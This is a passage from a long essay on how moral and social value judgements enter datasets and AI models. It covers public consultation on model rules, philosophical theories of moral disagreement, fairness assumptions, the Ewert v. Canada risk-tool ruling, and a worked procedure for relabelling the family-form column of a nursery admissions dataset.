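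Dierking and colleagues reversed some of the damage. They took versions of one model that had almost entirely lost both abilities and trained them to match answers to points of view. Both abilities recovered to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the models' usual answers stayed largely the same. The training exercises resembled the test, which may have helped.

The experiment shows what deliberately one-sided training can do. Companies combine many aims when they train a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how far such training has affected the products people use. The researchers also propose a method for keeping a model's answers near a chosen mix of views, and it worked in two early trials. Somebody still has to choose the mix, just as a developer who uses jury learning has to choose the jury.

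### Written values and public consultation

Developers now also write down how their models should behave. In Anthropic's original method, published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of principles, then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. Those choices replaced many of the labels that people would otherwise have supplied. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and the 2026 version gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which instructions take priority and which default behaviours a user or another company can change.

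Such documents address part of Talat and colleagues' criticism. A named company is responsible for the text, and a critic can quote the sentence they object to, which nobody could do with 1.7 million examples. But the text doesn't guarantee how a model will behave because, as Dierking and colleagues note, the model has to recognise which rule applies before it can follow one.

Both companies have asked the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public constitution, and it showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on the company's. The clearest effect on a released product was a single principle about respect for disability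 rights, which Anthropic added to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge model answers and compared their views with the Model Spec. It found broad agreement and revised some passages where people disagreed with the document.

These consultations let people help write the rules, which Delphi's crowd workers never did, but the companies choose the questions and decide which suggestions to adopt. Anthropic's project also selected principles supported across its participants' opinion groups. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it tends to leave out the questions on which communities divide, such as whether a child needs two married parents. The company then has to settle those questions without the public's help or leave them to the model's training.

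## What the cases share, and whether both communities can be right

In all six cases, people could reject a record or a model's answer even when nobody had mistyped anything. Some disputes were about a fact, a measurement or a standard. In others, people accepted a record but objected to what someone did with it.

| Case | What people disputed | Who set the standard | Who objected | What ended the dispute |
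|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery places in Ljubljana | Standard: should family form affect priority, and is a one-parent family "incomplete"? | 13 experts, with the authorities' approval | Nobody on record, though parents had little say | Nothing. The dataset preserves the rules of the 1980s |
| Same-sex spouses in the US census | Standard: can two women be spouses? Fact: who ticked the wrong box? | Congress and the Census Bureau | Campaigners and population researchers | A Supreme Court ruling changed the standard. Name checks and Social Security records narrowed the factual dispute |
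| Danish risk models | Use: may officials act on family circumstances? Measurement: do placements measure harm? | A benefits agency, a municipality and a research team | Amnesty International, the press and academic auditors | Gladsaxe shelved its model. The dispute over "Really Single" continues |
| Labelling experiment | Measurement: can factual answers stand in for a judgement that someone broke a rule? | The researchers who wrote the rules | Nobody. The researchers compared two sets of answers | The experiment showed that the answers differ, but not which set to use |
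| Offensive comments | Standard: whose sense of offence counts? | Whichever annotators were in the majority | Researchers who study the outvoted annotators | Nothing, though some datasets now keep every label |
| Models of moral judgement | Use: may a model trained on opinions give verdicts? | Forum users, crowd workers and developers | Talat and colleagues | Nothing. Delphi's creators only restated its purpose |

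The census dispute is the only one over a standard that ended, and it took a court to end it. Evidence helped more when people disagreed about a fact or a measurement.

### Where the value sits

The cases also differ in where the value judgement entered, which affects who can find it and how to remove it. In Ljubljana, part of it was in the word "incomplete", which any parent could see and object to, and part was in the rule table that gave some kinds of family a stronger claim. Removing the judgement would require changing both.

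In the census, the judgement was made in a data-cleaning step, so neither the couples who filled in the form nor researchers with the public data file could see it.

The value judgement is even harder to locate in the Danish search for unusual households, which has no rule about grandmothers or divorce that a critic could ask the agency to delete. The judgement is in treating an unusual home as suspicious, and it would remain if the agency removed marital status from the inputs. In a comment filter, the judgement can be in the choice of annotators, even if the developer has no opinion about divorce.

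An auditor who searches a dataset for loaded words will therefore find only some of its value judgements. To tell whether any of these are mistaken, the auditor also needs some idea of what makes a moral label wrong.

### An argument that somebody must be mistaken

Suppose a mother and daughter live together, just the two of them. A clerk in community A records the family as "incomplete", and a clerk in community B records it as "complete". Both clerks know that the family has one parent, and both know how the daughter is doing at school. Suppose also that both use "complete" to mean that a family has everything a family ought to have.

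Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives a short argument that applies to them. Let *p* be the claim that this family is complete.

1. B's clerk believes *p*, and A's clerk believes not-*p*.
2. If *p*, then A's clerk believes something untrue.
3. If not-*p*, then B's clerk believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So one of the clerks has made a mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on what the disagreement is about, so it seems to prove that no disagreement is ever faultless, even one about whether Matisse was a better painter than Picasso. Realists accept the conclusion. Relativists usually reject step 1, and Kölbel himself rewrites step 4. Pluralists can accept every step but doubt that *p* captures what the clerks disagree about.

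### At most one label is right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes realists as taking moral claims at face value. They think "Nigel ought to keep his promise" is meant to state a fact, just like "Nyx is a black cat", and that some moral claims are true. On this view, either the mother and daughter lack something that a family ought to have or they don't, whatever their neighbours think. Realists can still allow that a vague word has borderline cases with no right answer.

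Realism fits the way people treat their own moral beliefs. Hardly anyone thinks the wrongness of slavery is a matter of taste or local custom. A clerk who stops writing "incomplete" will probably think she used to be wrong about these families, not merely that her preferences have changed.

Realists also have an explanation for why people disagree so much. A's clerk may overestimate how badly children of lone parents do, or B's clerk may underestimate it. Self-interest, prejudice and a lack of imagination can also distort moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it too early to give up on agreement because secular moral reasoning is relatively new.

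It is hard to show who is right. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope for. One possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who traced higher rates of certain kinds of violence among white people in the American South than in the North to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, whose reputation for retaliation had helped protect their cattle. Other researchers argue that the moral difference can't be explained by one side missing a fact. Critics reply that people who haven't examined their views systematically aren't in the best conditions for inquiry. Philosophers also disagree about whether emotion distorts moral judgement or informs it, so nobody can yet say how much disagreement about families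 is radical.

Kölbel argues that if both clerks have all the relevant evidence and reason flawlessly, it is puzzling that their method could lead one of them to a falsehood. An uncompromising realist can reply that a question may have an answer that nobody can establish. Enoch defends his own form of realism against arguments from disagreement in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, and suspects that these arguments seem plausible partly because people confuse several different ones. But even if realism is true, an analyst with both communities' files would know that some of the labels are wrong but not which ones.

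Collecting more labels might not help. Gilbert Harman and John Mackie argued that upbringing and culture explain people's moral beliefs equally well whether or not there are moral facts. If so, a thousand more labels from A would be evidence about A's clerks but not about families. Some realists answer that moral facts do explain events, for instance when people's kindness leads others to cooperate with them. Another reply is that anyone who thinks their own moral view is justified must already think they are sensitive to moral truth. An opponent of realism who calls A's label unjust would have to explain why that judgement is an exception.

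### Each label is right by its own standard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) takes as its reference point the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On this view, "This family is incomplete" could be true by A's standards and false by B's, but not true or false absolutely.

Relativists point out that people rarely settle fundamental moral disputes between societies by exposing a mistake. Their opponents have tried to derive a single morality from practical reason, as Kant did, or from human nature, as Aristotle did. But disputes about those theories look as hard to settle as the original moral disputes. Relativism also allows that members of a community can be wrong by its own standard. If A's basic standard is that every child needs two devoted adults, and a grandmother upstairs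 meets that need, then A's clerk is wrong.

One objection is that relativism makes the disagreement disappear. If A's clerk means "incomplete by our standards" and B's clerk means "complete by ours", both can be right, just as two people in different cities can be right when one says the sun is shining and the other says it isn't. Kölbel adds a problem about changing one's mind. Suppose that on Monday a clerk believes that the family is incomplete and also that she disapproves of it, but by Wednesday she has changed her mind. She will want to say that her Monday belief about the family was false but her belief about her own attitude was true. If "incomplete" just meant "I disapprove", she would have to accept that both were true. Kölbel thinks a similar problem arises if the word refers to a group's standards.

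A relativist can reply that the clerks still have conflicting attitudes. If the two communities share a register with one box for each family, only one of them can get its way. But Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, finds earlier attempts to solve the problem inadequate. She argues that relativists either give up the idea that members of different communities can morally disagree, or end up with disagreements that are always faultless and so have no "epistemic significance". In the second case, B's label would presumably give A's clerk no reason to reconsider her own.

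The more serious objection concerns injustice within a community. Suppose A's standards imply that a lone mother deserves less respect, and she protests. If A's standards determine what is true in A, she seems wrong by definition. Relativists can answer that a community's basic standards may condemn its own practices. Opponents of slavery in the United States, for example, could appeal to values that many Americans already held. This reply works only if the community has such values, and an unjust community with sufficiently consistent standards might not.

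It is also unclear whose standards apply to the mother. She may belong to a town, a church and a group of single parents, each with a different view of her family. Making the truth relative to each individual would avoid that problem but lose the shared standard that made relativism attractive.

Some philosophers therefore limit what can count as a true morality. David Wong thinks there can be several, but each must promote cooperation and allow individuals to flourish. David Copp holds that any justified moral code must promote basic needs, including self-respect. Neither condition seems to settle how many parents a family ought to have. Copp's condition might still rule out a practice that taught the daughter to see her home as defective, even in a community that values marriage highly.

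Relativism also doesn't imply that A and B should leave each other's labels alone, although people often associate it with tolerance. If moral truth depends on a society's standards, "people ought to be tolerant" could be false in an intolerant society.

### Neither clerk has made a mistake

Kölbel wants to keep both the disagreement and the absence of fault. He says one clerk accepts the same claim that the other rejects, but the claim's truth depends on the perspective from which someone evaluates it. He compares this to a view on which "it is raining" is one claim that can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Step 4 then becomes the principle that it is a mistake to believe a claim that isn't true from one's own perspective. If the clerks have different perspectives, neither has to be mistaken.

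The idea that both sides of a disagreement can be right is most plausible for matters of taste. If two people count the chairs in a room and get different numbers, at least one of them has miscounted. But a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will still let a child believe it is delicious. The child can still make a mistake, for instance by calling it delicious while having no desire to eat it. A clerk could be open to similar criticism if she filed every one-parent family as incomplete but thought her widowed sister's family lacked nothing.

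However, disagreements about families may not be enough like disagreements about ice cream. Kölbel lists moral value among the possible areas of faultless disagreement, but he takes most of his examples from taste, where he thinks the intuition is strongest. People who disagree about sardines can order different meals, but the mother has to live with whatever the register calls her family. The philosopher Huw Price argues that people discuss their disagreements because they assume someone is wrong, and that they pool their knowledge through discussion. If nobody assumed that someone was wrong about families, A's clerk would have less reason to listen to the mother.

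Kölbel agrees that discussion is valuable, but replies that the most sensible language would allow faultless disagreement in some areas and not in others. That leaves open which kind of area "incomplete" belongs to, and the communities may disagree about this too. B might think each family should decide how many parents to have at home, while A thinks it is everyone's concern.

Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, though relativists are among the exceptions. One problem is that nobody can occupy both perspectives at once. B's clerk considers the family complete, so to her A's label is false. She can say her colleague in A made no mistake in reaching it, but she can't consistently call both labels true.

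### Several values and one box

In Ljubljana, a single official could have wanted places to go to the neediest families and also wanted the nursery to treat every kind of family alike. Both aims are reasonable, and they lead to different labels for the same rows. Value pluralists think many moral conflicts are like this, involving several real values that can't be reduced to one. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Value Kaleidoscope*, distinguish this view from relativism, which they define as the view that no moral system is more correct than another. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called himself a pluralist and rejected the label "relativist". He thought liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, could be objective values and still conflict, with no common scale for weighing them.

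A pluralist could say that "incomplete" expresses the value of having two parents committed to a child, and that "complete" expresses equal respect for families whose members care for one another. The mother and daughter may lack the first good and fully have the second. On this account, each clerk must leave something out because the register has only one box. This view explains better than the others why a thoughtful person can be drawn to both labels.

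The dataset built by Sorensen and colleagues shows what a pluralist record might contain. For lying to protect a friend's feelings, it lists honesty as a reason against and the friend's well-being as a reason in favour. GPT-4, a language model, supplied 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations, which the researchers took from questions people typed into Delphi's website. In a sample, all three annotators approved 91 per cent of the entries. Annotators suggested a missing consideration only 0.35 per cent of the time, perhaps because coverage was good or just because writing one took extra effort. Separately, 613 people from varied backgrounds marked which values they agreed with and looked for missing perspectives. The researchers found no significant differences between groups, but all the participants lived in the United States.

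An objectivist may ask why, if both values are real, there isn't also a fact about which matters more for this family. Berlin replied that, for many pairs of values, a common measure is implausible. But if reason can't settle the conflict, the pluralist concedes something to the relativist. Pluralists and relativists still differ about what counts as a value. A pluralist can deny that contempt for single mothers is a value at all, even in a community where most people feel it. The pluralist then has to explain how to tell real values from supposed ones, which is the same problem the realist faces.

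### Can "incomplete" be split in two?

The argument about the clerks assumed that they meant the same thing by "complete", but they might not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, different societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it. The same could be true of a complete family. The clerks would then partly be talking about different things, and an analyst might try replacing the thick term with a plain description.

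Separabilist philosophers think a thick term has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. "Selfish", for example, means putting oneself first to a certain degree and being bad for that reason. "Incomplete" would mean having one parent at home and lacking something as a result, and B's clerk could accept the description but reject the evaluation.

In 1958, Philippa Foot argued for a tighter connection. Anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must, she said, accept that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. Critics reply that the same reasoning would force anyone who recognises an overt sexual display to condemn it as lewd, which many people consistently refuse to do. Similarly, someone can acknowledge that there is one parent at home without agreeing that anything is missing. A defender of Foot could answer that a word can apply even when someone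 refuses to use it, as "prune" applies to a dried plum.

Inseparabilists think the description and evaluation can't be separated. They often rely on an argument from John McDowell, who doubted that an outsider could learn to apply such a word correctly without understanding the values behind it. Suppose an outsider has to sort families as A's clerks would, using only the rule "one parent at home". One father is a sailor who is away for ten months a year, one boy lives with both his grandparents, and one girl's uncle has moved in after her father's death. To sort these families, the outsider would probably need to know what A thinks a second parent is for.

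Separabilists can accept this and still reject McDowell's conclusion. Stephan Burton proposed that a thick term means something like "bad in virtue of some particular instance" of the description. The evaluation then helps determine which instances count, so there need not be a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases as the term.

Whether a neutral description picks out the same families matters more to someone renaming a category than which theory is right. If it does, the new name removes the ranking without reclassifying any family, but otherwise replacing the old word throughout the file will introduce factual errors. For example, the boy with two grandparents might go from "incomplete", which was correct by A's standard, to "one parent at home", which is false. To check for such errors, an analyst could ask A's clerks to sort the same 200 families under each heading. If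 30 of them changed category, somebody would have to recheck those families' files.

Even with an exact match, people may still read the new name as the old one. Some philosophers would expect this, because they think the evaluation comes from how people use a word and isn't part of its meaning.

### Accurate records or equal groups

Analysts face a related choice when a dataset shows a difference between groups. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes a construct, such as a university applicant's potential, from the grades and test scores used to estimate it. The paper calls the unobservable qualities the construct space and the recorded ones the observed space. To infer one from the other, an analyst has to assume how the two are related.

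Under one assumption, "what you see is what you get", the records reflect people as they are. The recorded difference between any two people must be close to the true one:

|true difference − recorded difference| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same spread of true qualities, even if their records differ. To compare two groups, Friedler and colleagues use the smallest average amount by which someone would have to shift one group's values to match the other's. The assumption is that this amount is close to zero in the construct space.

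Suppose the invented fostering agency scores homes for stability from 0 to 100. Married couples average 70 and lone parents 60. If the records are accurate, lone parents' homes really are less stable on average. If the groups are equal, the assessors have marked lone parents down:

60 = 60 − 0 (accurate records)

60 = 70 − 10 (equal groups)

The dataset contains only the 60, so neither ten thousand more files from the same assessors nor a test on held-back cases would reveal which equation was right. There could also be both a real difference of four points and a distortion of six. Friedler and colleagues note that biased records and true differences can occur together.

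Whether the agency adjusts the scores affects who gets a child. Suppose it accepts homes that score at least 65, and a lone parent has 62 while a married couple has 66. If the records are accurate, accepting only the couple is correct. If the assessors marked every lone parent down by 10, the lone parent's true score is 72, and the agency has turned away the more stable home. Adding 10 points to every lone parent's score would correct that mistake, but if the records were accurate, it would lead the agency to accept homes below the standard.

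Friedler and colleagues prove that the assumptions support different methods. If the records are accurate, a program treats similar people similarly as long as it gives similar results to people with similar records. This guarantee fails for yes-or-no decisions, because two nearly identical people can be on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the groups are equal, a program avoids discrimination by giving each group a similar spread of results. If the groups actually differ, this second method would disadvantage the better-performing group.

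The two assumptions can't both hold when the records differ substantially between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out for students' grades. In *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, a later version of their work, Friedler and colleagues consider keeping the data unchanged a value judgement too, because it implies that the data contain no structural bias and that reproducing them would be just.

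Evidence from outside the dataset can sometimes help. The Census Bureau had Social Security records, and Danish researchers could compare placements with adults' reports of childhood abuse. But the new source may be biased too, since adults from one kind of family might be more willing to report abuse than adults from another. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents a method for balancing several definitions of fairness, and acknowledges that the method can correct a biased record only if the labels it treats as ground truth are close to reality. The available data usually can't fully settle whether they are.

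"We're all equal" also has a reading that no evidence could refute. Someone may accept that the groups differ but think the decision should ignore the difference because its causes were outside people's control. For example, lone parents might have less stable homes only because they pay more of their income in rent. Whether to hold that against them is a moral question, even though ignoring the difference involves the same mathematics as assuming the groups are equal.

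Both assumptions also require agreement about what the agency is trying to measure. Friedler and colleagues define the construct space as one where the distances between people are already correct for the task. The clerks in A and B don't agree about what to measure. A's clerk could accept that lone parents are as loving, solvent and reliable as married couples, and that every record is accurate, and still write "incomplete", because to her a second parent is part of what makes a family complete.

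## How analysts can choose the standard

The clerks in communities A and B may never agree about what makes a family complete, but a nursery has to send out its letters by a deadline. An analyst therefore has to keep, change or drop the disputed column before anyone knows whether one of the clerks is mistaken. Even keeping the column applies someone's standard, so part of the practical question is who has the right to choose.

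### Agreeing on a principle without agreeing on morality

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that developers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. One reason is that no existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Each of the main Western theories either has implications that strike people as badly wrong or leaves too much undecided. The other reason is that even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everyone, so a machine built on it would impose it on people with reasonable objections. Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination when the technology is powerful.

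He asks instead what principles free and equal people could accept for one subject while keeping their other beliefs. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. A's clerk might want to help lone parents because she thinks their children lack something, while B's clerk might want to help them because she thinks every parent should be able to hold a job. Both could accept that nursery places should go first to children who have nobody to look after them during working hours.

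Gabriel looks to human rights for principles with support across cultures. He doesn't conclude that a machine should simply follow local opinion, because a society can widely support an oppressive practice. In his view, rights against violence have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods such as housing and education would give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind of right settles whether a lone parent should rank above a couple.

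A religious critic could reply that the search for shared principles isn't neutral. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains that for Rawls, the reasons behind the most basic political rules must come from common sense and uncontroversial science, not from anyone's religion or philosophy. A critic who believes God intended every child to have a married mother and father would have to leave out his main reason, and he might also reject Rawls's starting point that people are free and equal in his sense of those words. Gabriel could answer that a rule based on the critic's religion would impose more on other people than the childcare principle imposes on him. That answer is good for nursery places but weaker for the census, because any rule about the word "spouse" must address whether two women can be married.

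*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which is about AI assistants, argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible in a discussion. An analyst can use a shared principle and still meet that demand by recording that A's clerk accepts the rule about childcare but thinks it misses something important about families.

### Following the law

The best case for following the law is that analysts don't have to impose their own morality. Legislators answer to voters, the rules are public, and courts can correct officials who break them. But the law may permit opposite practices in neighbouring industries, and it may be unjust.

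In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. Congress passed it when many lenders refused married women credit in their own names. Yet most states let car insurers charge single drivers more than married ones, on the grounds that married drivers make fewer claims. An analyst who moved from a bank to an insurer could find colleagues routinely using a column that the bank was forbidden to use. The analyst can learn from the law what is allowed in each job, but not whether the insurer's practice is fair.

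Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, and make the data as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits or a place in education. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so an analyst has to check the current start date as well as the text. Even where the duties apply, the requirement that data be "free of errors" doesn't settle whether "incomplete" is an error.

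### Ewert v. Canada

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide what "accurate" means for a risk score. Jeffrey Ewert is a prisoner who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The prison service used five tools to assess prisoners for psychopathy or the risk of reoffending, and results from some of them influenced decisions about his security level, parole and escorted absences. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who weren't Indigenous. Ewert argued that the service had failed in its legal duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible.

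The government replied that this duty covered only the gathering and recording of information. Two of the nine judges largely agreed. They took "information" to mean facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record, and said the service only had to record the test scores correctly. The other seven held that the duty also covered errors of measurement, because a correctly recorded score can still be inaccurate if it predicts badly.

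Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools gave wrong results for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and could have investigated it, but had done no research on these tools. The majority therefore declared that the service had broken the law. All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, partly because the evidence didn't show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

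The court said the service could keep using the tools only if it researched whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and that it might then have to restrict or abandon them. The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), adds that Ewert would still need a separate court case to challenge any decision about him.

One of the five tools, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, includes a question about family structure. On a personal website, MacDonald gives the wording as "Lived with both biological parents to age 16 (except for death of parent)". The tool also scores marital status. The State of Tennessee's *Risk Appraisal Guide* includes the same question about parents, and a "no" adds one point. The court ruled on the tools as a whole and didn't rely on this question, but the question shows how family history can enter a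 risk score.

In a 2005 prison service study, 63 per cent of Indigenous offenders had been adopted or placed in foster or group homes as children, compared with 36 per cent of other offenders. Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools*, connect this to the "Sixties Scoop", when social services removed a disproportionate number of Indigenous children from their families, often without sufficient cause. A prisoner could therefore score as more dangerous because the state had taken him from his parents.

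The effect of this one question is modest. In the revised version of the guide, according to *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, the answer adds between −2 and +2 points to a total that runs from −34 to +46. If only people who had been adopted or in care answered "no", the average gap between the groups would be

(0.63 − 0.36) × 4 = 1.08 points

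In the 2026 talk *Rethinking Risk*, forensic psychologist Nijdam-Jones gives slightly different weights, −2 and +3, which would make the gap 1.35. But other questions, such as those about school and alcohol, may add points for the same history.

The tool includes the question because, in the group used to develop it, people who hadn't grown up with both parents more often committed further violence. If the question predicts equally well for Indigenous prisoners, removing it would make the forecasts less accurate. The court noted that inaccurate tools can also underestimate risk, which endangers the public.

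Giguère and colleagues examined a related question using records of 20,517 men assessed with a tool used in Quebec. Among men with the same underlying level of risk, the odds that an assessor had recorded a "problematic family environment during childhood" were nearly twice as high for Indigenous men as for other men. The tool as a whole predicted new convictions in both groups, but less well for Indigenous men. A randomly chosen man who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't 72 per cent of the time among Indigenous men and 77 per cent of the time among other men.

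That difference may reflect real differences in childhood conditions caused by colonial policy, as Giguère and colleagues explain, so it doesn't prove that the question is biased. In an older tool they tested, a question about bad relationships with parents differed in the opposite direction. More research could show how well each question predicts, but not whether a prison service should hold the effects of the state's own policy against a prisoner.

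The service was slow to do the research. The Office of the Correctional Investigator, which independently oversees federal prisons, found in its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) that no validated tool had yet been developed for or by Indigenous peoples. The report cites a review of 91 studies of 22 tools. Most of the tools met a minimum standard but predicted less accurately for Indigenous people. Public Safety Canada now considers the evidence good enough to use Static-99R, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, with people of Indigenous heritage, but not the related Static-2002R.

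### Majorities, the people affected and experts

A majority decision gives everyone's view equal weight, so it is a reasonable way to choose when a system can apply only one rule. But the majority may suffer none of the harm, and the same minority may lose every time. In Gladsaxe, the council backed the model for identifying children at risk almost unanimously, but the municipality dropped it to keep residents' trust. A council vote is still better than a majority vote among annotators, because councillors hear each other's reasons and can be removed by voters.

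The people affected by a system often know things its designers don't, such as what it's like to have "incomplete" on a form. In participatory design, they help choose the categories and the purpose before anyone builds the system. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) describes plans for a circle of Indigenous elders, researchers and community workers to guide its research. The Service also planned to train its researchers in the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), which are meant to give First Nations communities control over data about them.

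It can be hard to say who counts as affected. A nursery's rules affect lone parents, but also the couples whose children miss out. People can also take part without having any power. The circle's role, for example, is to guide and advise. The Correctional Investigator reports that Indigenous-led researchers had already told the prison service what a new risk tool would require, and that there appeared to be no concrete plans for next steps.

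Experts are best placed to find measurement errors, but they can't use that knowledge to decide which values to prefer. At Ewert's trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools were probably less reliable for Indigenous people to some degree, but he couldn't say whether the effect was "subtle and tolerable" or "profound and intolerable". Research could measure the size of the effect, but how much a prison service should tolerate is a moral and legal question. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, so the judge also had to decide which expert to believe.

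### Using several standards side by side

An analyst can also apply several standards and report all the results, so that readers can see where the standards disagree and how often. In the nursery dataset, the experts and someone who treats every family as complete would need to argue only about the 648 rows on which they differ.

Sorensen and colleagues built a program called Kaleido that lists the values for and against an action. For driving at the speed limit, it lists efficiency in favour and safety against. It also lists "rule-following" against, although driving at the limit doesn't break the rule, so somebody has to check such lists.

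The main objection to showing two labels is that it postpones the choice, since a child either gets a place or doesn't. How the labels are presented may also affect an official's decision. Nijdam-Jones describes an experiment in which forensic professionals read one of three reports on the same Indigenous offender. One listed only standard risk factors, another added his background separately, and the third used his background to explain the risk. Those who read the third report saw less risk and were more likely to favour parole, while those whose report left out his background made the harshest decisions. A second standard may have little effect if an agency puts it in an appendix.

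### Leaving the feature out

Removing the disputed column is simple and stops a model from using marital status or family form directly. The US ban on using marital status in lending decisions works partly this way. But other columns can act as proxies.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them married, and 80 per cent of the married applicants and 10 per cent of the others have a joint bank account. That makes 400 married and 50 unmarried people with joint accounts, so 89 per cent of applicants with joint accounts are married. If the lender's past decisions favoured married people, a model trained on them can learn to favour joint accounts, even if marital status is removed from the data. Removing the joint account column too may just shift the weight to a surname or a second income. The lender also needs marital status to test for this, so keeping it in a separate file that only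 auditors use is better than deleting it.

The nursery dataset has no proxies for family form, because it contains every combination of answers exactly once. In real applications, housing and money would probably help predict whether a child had one parent or two. But even without proxies, deleting the family-form column doesn't produce a standard anyone chose.

Without family form, the most accurate program possible gives each combination of the other seven answers its most common label. For an only child, "completed" and "incomplete" families always share a label, so they outvote the other two forms. That changes 102 labels for complete families and 114 for foster families. With two children, the four forms split two against two in 114 cases, and the program gets two rows wrong whichever label it picks:

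102 + 114 + (2 × 114) = 444 changed rows

Every family now gets the same priority, but how high it is depends on the number of rows for each kind of family. In a real file with mostly two-parent families, the program would give everyone roughly the priority of a two-parent family.

### A procedure, tried on the nursery data

Each option is useful for part of the decision. The law sets limits, experts can test the measurements, and the people affected can say how a category affects them. An analyst can combine these in eight steps.

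An analyst can start by correcting errors of fact. The nursery rows don't describe real families, so they contain no wrongly recorded parents. But the analyst can fix the mistake in the online description and look for the experts' definition of "complete" in their 1985 project report. Real applications would need checking against other records. Olave and colleagues designed their form to collect only answers that staff could verify.

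Analysts can then state what the decision is for. The nursery rules combine two kinds of need. Parents' jobs affect who can look after a child during the day. "Social conditions" is about how well the parents bring the child up, and it counts indulgent parents and "privileged" children as slightly problematic. That feature might belong in the rules if the authorities want to help children with difficulties at home, but it has no obvious place there if they want to provide childcare for working parents. Suppose they choose childcare, the purpose both clerks could accept.

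Next, analysts can try to replace the disputed feature with a direct measure of what matters. Instead of asking about family form, the nursery could ask how many working hours a week nobody is available to look after the child. A lone mother who works 40 hours and whose own mother covers 30 of them would report 10. A married woman who works 40 hours while her husband is abroad would report 40, so her child would now have the stronger claim. However, parents could understate a grandmother's help, and the nursery would struggle to check.

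A replacement can also contain a hidden norm. Nijdam-Jones quotes a report on a man from a remote community who did odd jobs such as mending a fence and selling caribou meat. The assessor recorded a history of employment problems because the man had never held a job for long and had sold drugs. His lack of steady work may have had more to do with the local labour market than with him. A childcare question that counted only registered childminders would similarly leave out care provided by grandmothers.

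The fourth step is to relabel the data under each standard that people actually defend, and count the changes:

| How the rules treat family form | Rows that differ from the experts' labels | Change in priority |
|---|---|---|
| Every family counts as complete | 648 | All down |
| Step-families and one-parent families count as complete, foster families keep their priority | 318 | All down |
| Every family gets a foster family's priority | 672 | All up |
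| The column is missing | 444 | Some up, some down |

The question about childcare hours can't appear in this table because nobody collected the answers. The analyst would have to test the question on new applications.

After counting the rows, the analyst should find out who gains and who loses. All 648 changes lower a child's priority, and more than half affect children in foster families. But the nursery has a fixed number of places, so every child who falls below the cut-off makes room for another. The analyst should rank last year's real applicants under both standards and compare the two lists of 300. If the lists share 285 names, 15 children lose a place and 15 others gain one, and somebody can read all 30 files. A change of class can move a child many places. On the sample list printed by Olave and colleagues, the children ranked 27th and 40th have the same weighted score, 3.11, but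 the child ranked 27th is in a higher class.

The results should then go to a body that is accountable for the standard it chooses. Olave and colleagues suggest giving a committee of non-specialists a moderator, so its members can concentrate on the rules and the difficult cases. Unlike the committee in Ljubljana, this body must be able to change the categories. It should include lone parents, step-parents and foster parents as well as couples, and publish its reasons. For example, it might decide that the city has a special responsibility for foster children and choose the standard that changes 318 rows.

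Record the choice with the data. Researchers often use a datasheet, a document that explains where a dataset came from, how its makers labelled it and what it is suitable for. Sorensen and colleagues published one with theirs. For the nursery data, it could say:

- "complete" means that two adults in the home share the child's care;
- the city authority decided on a given date to treat step-families and one-parent families as complete;
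- this changed 318 labels, and the original ones are in a separate column;
- two members disagreed because they thought lone parents needed extra help.

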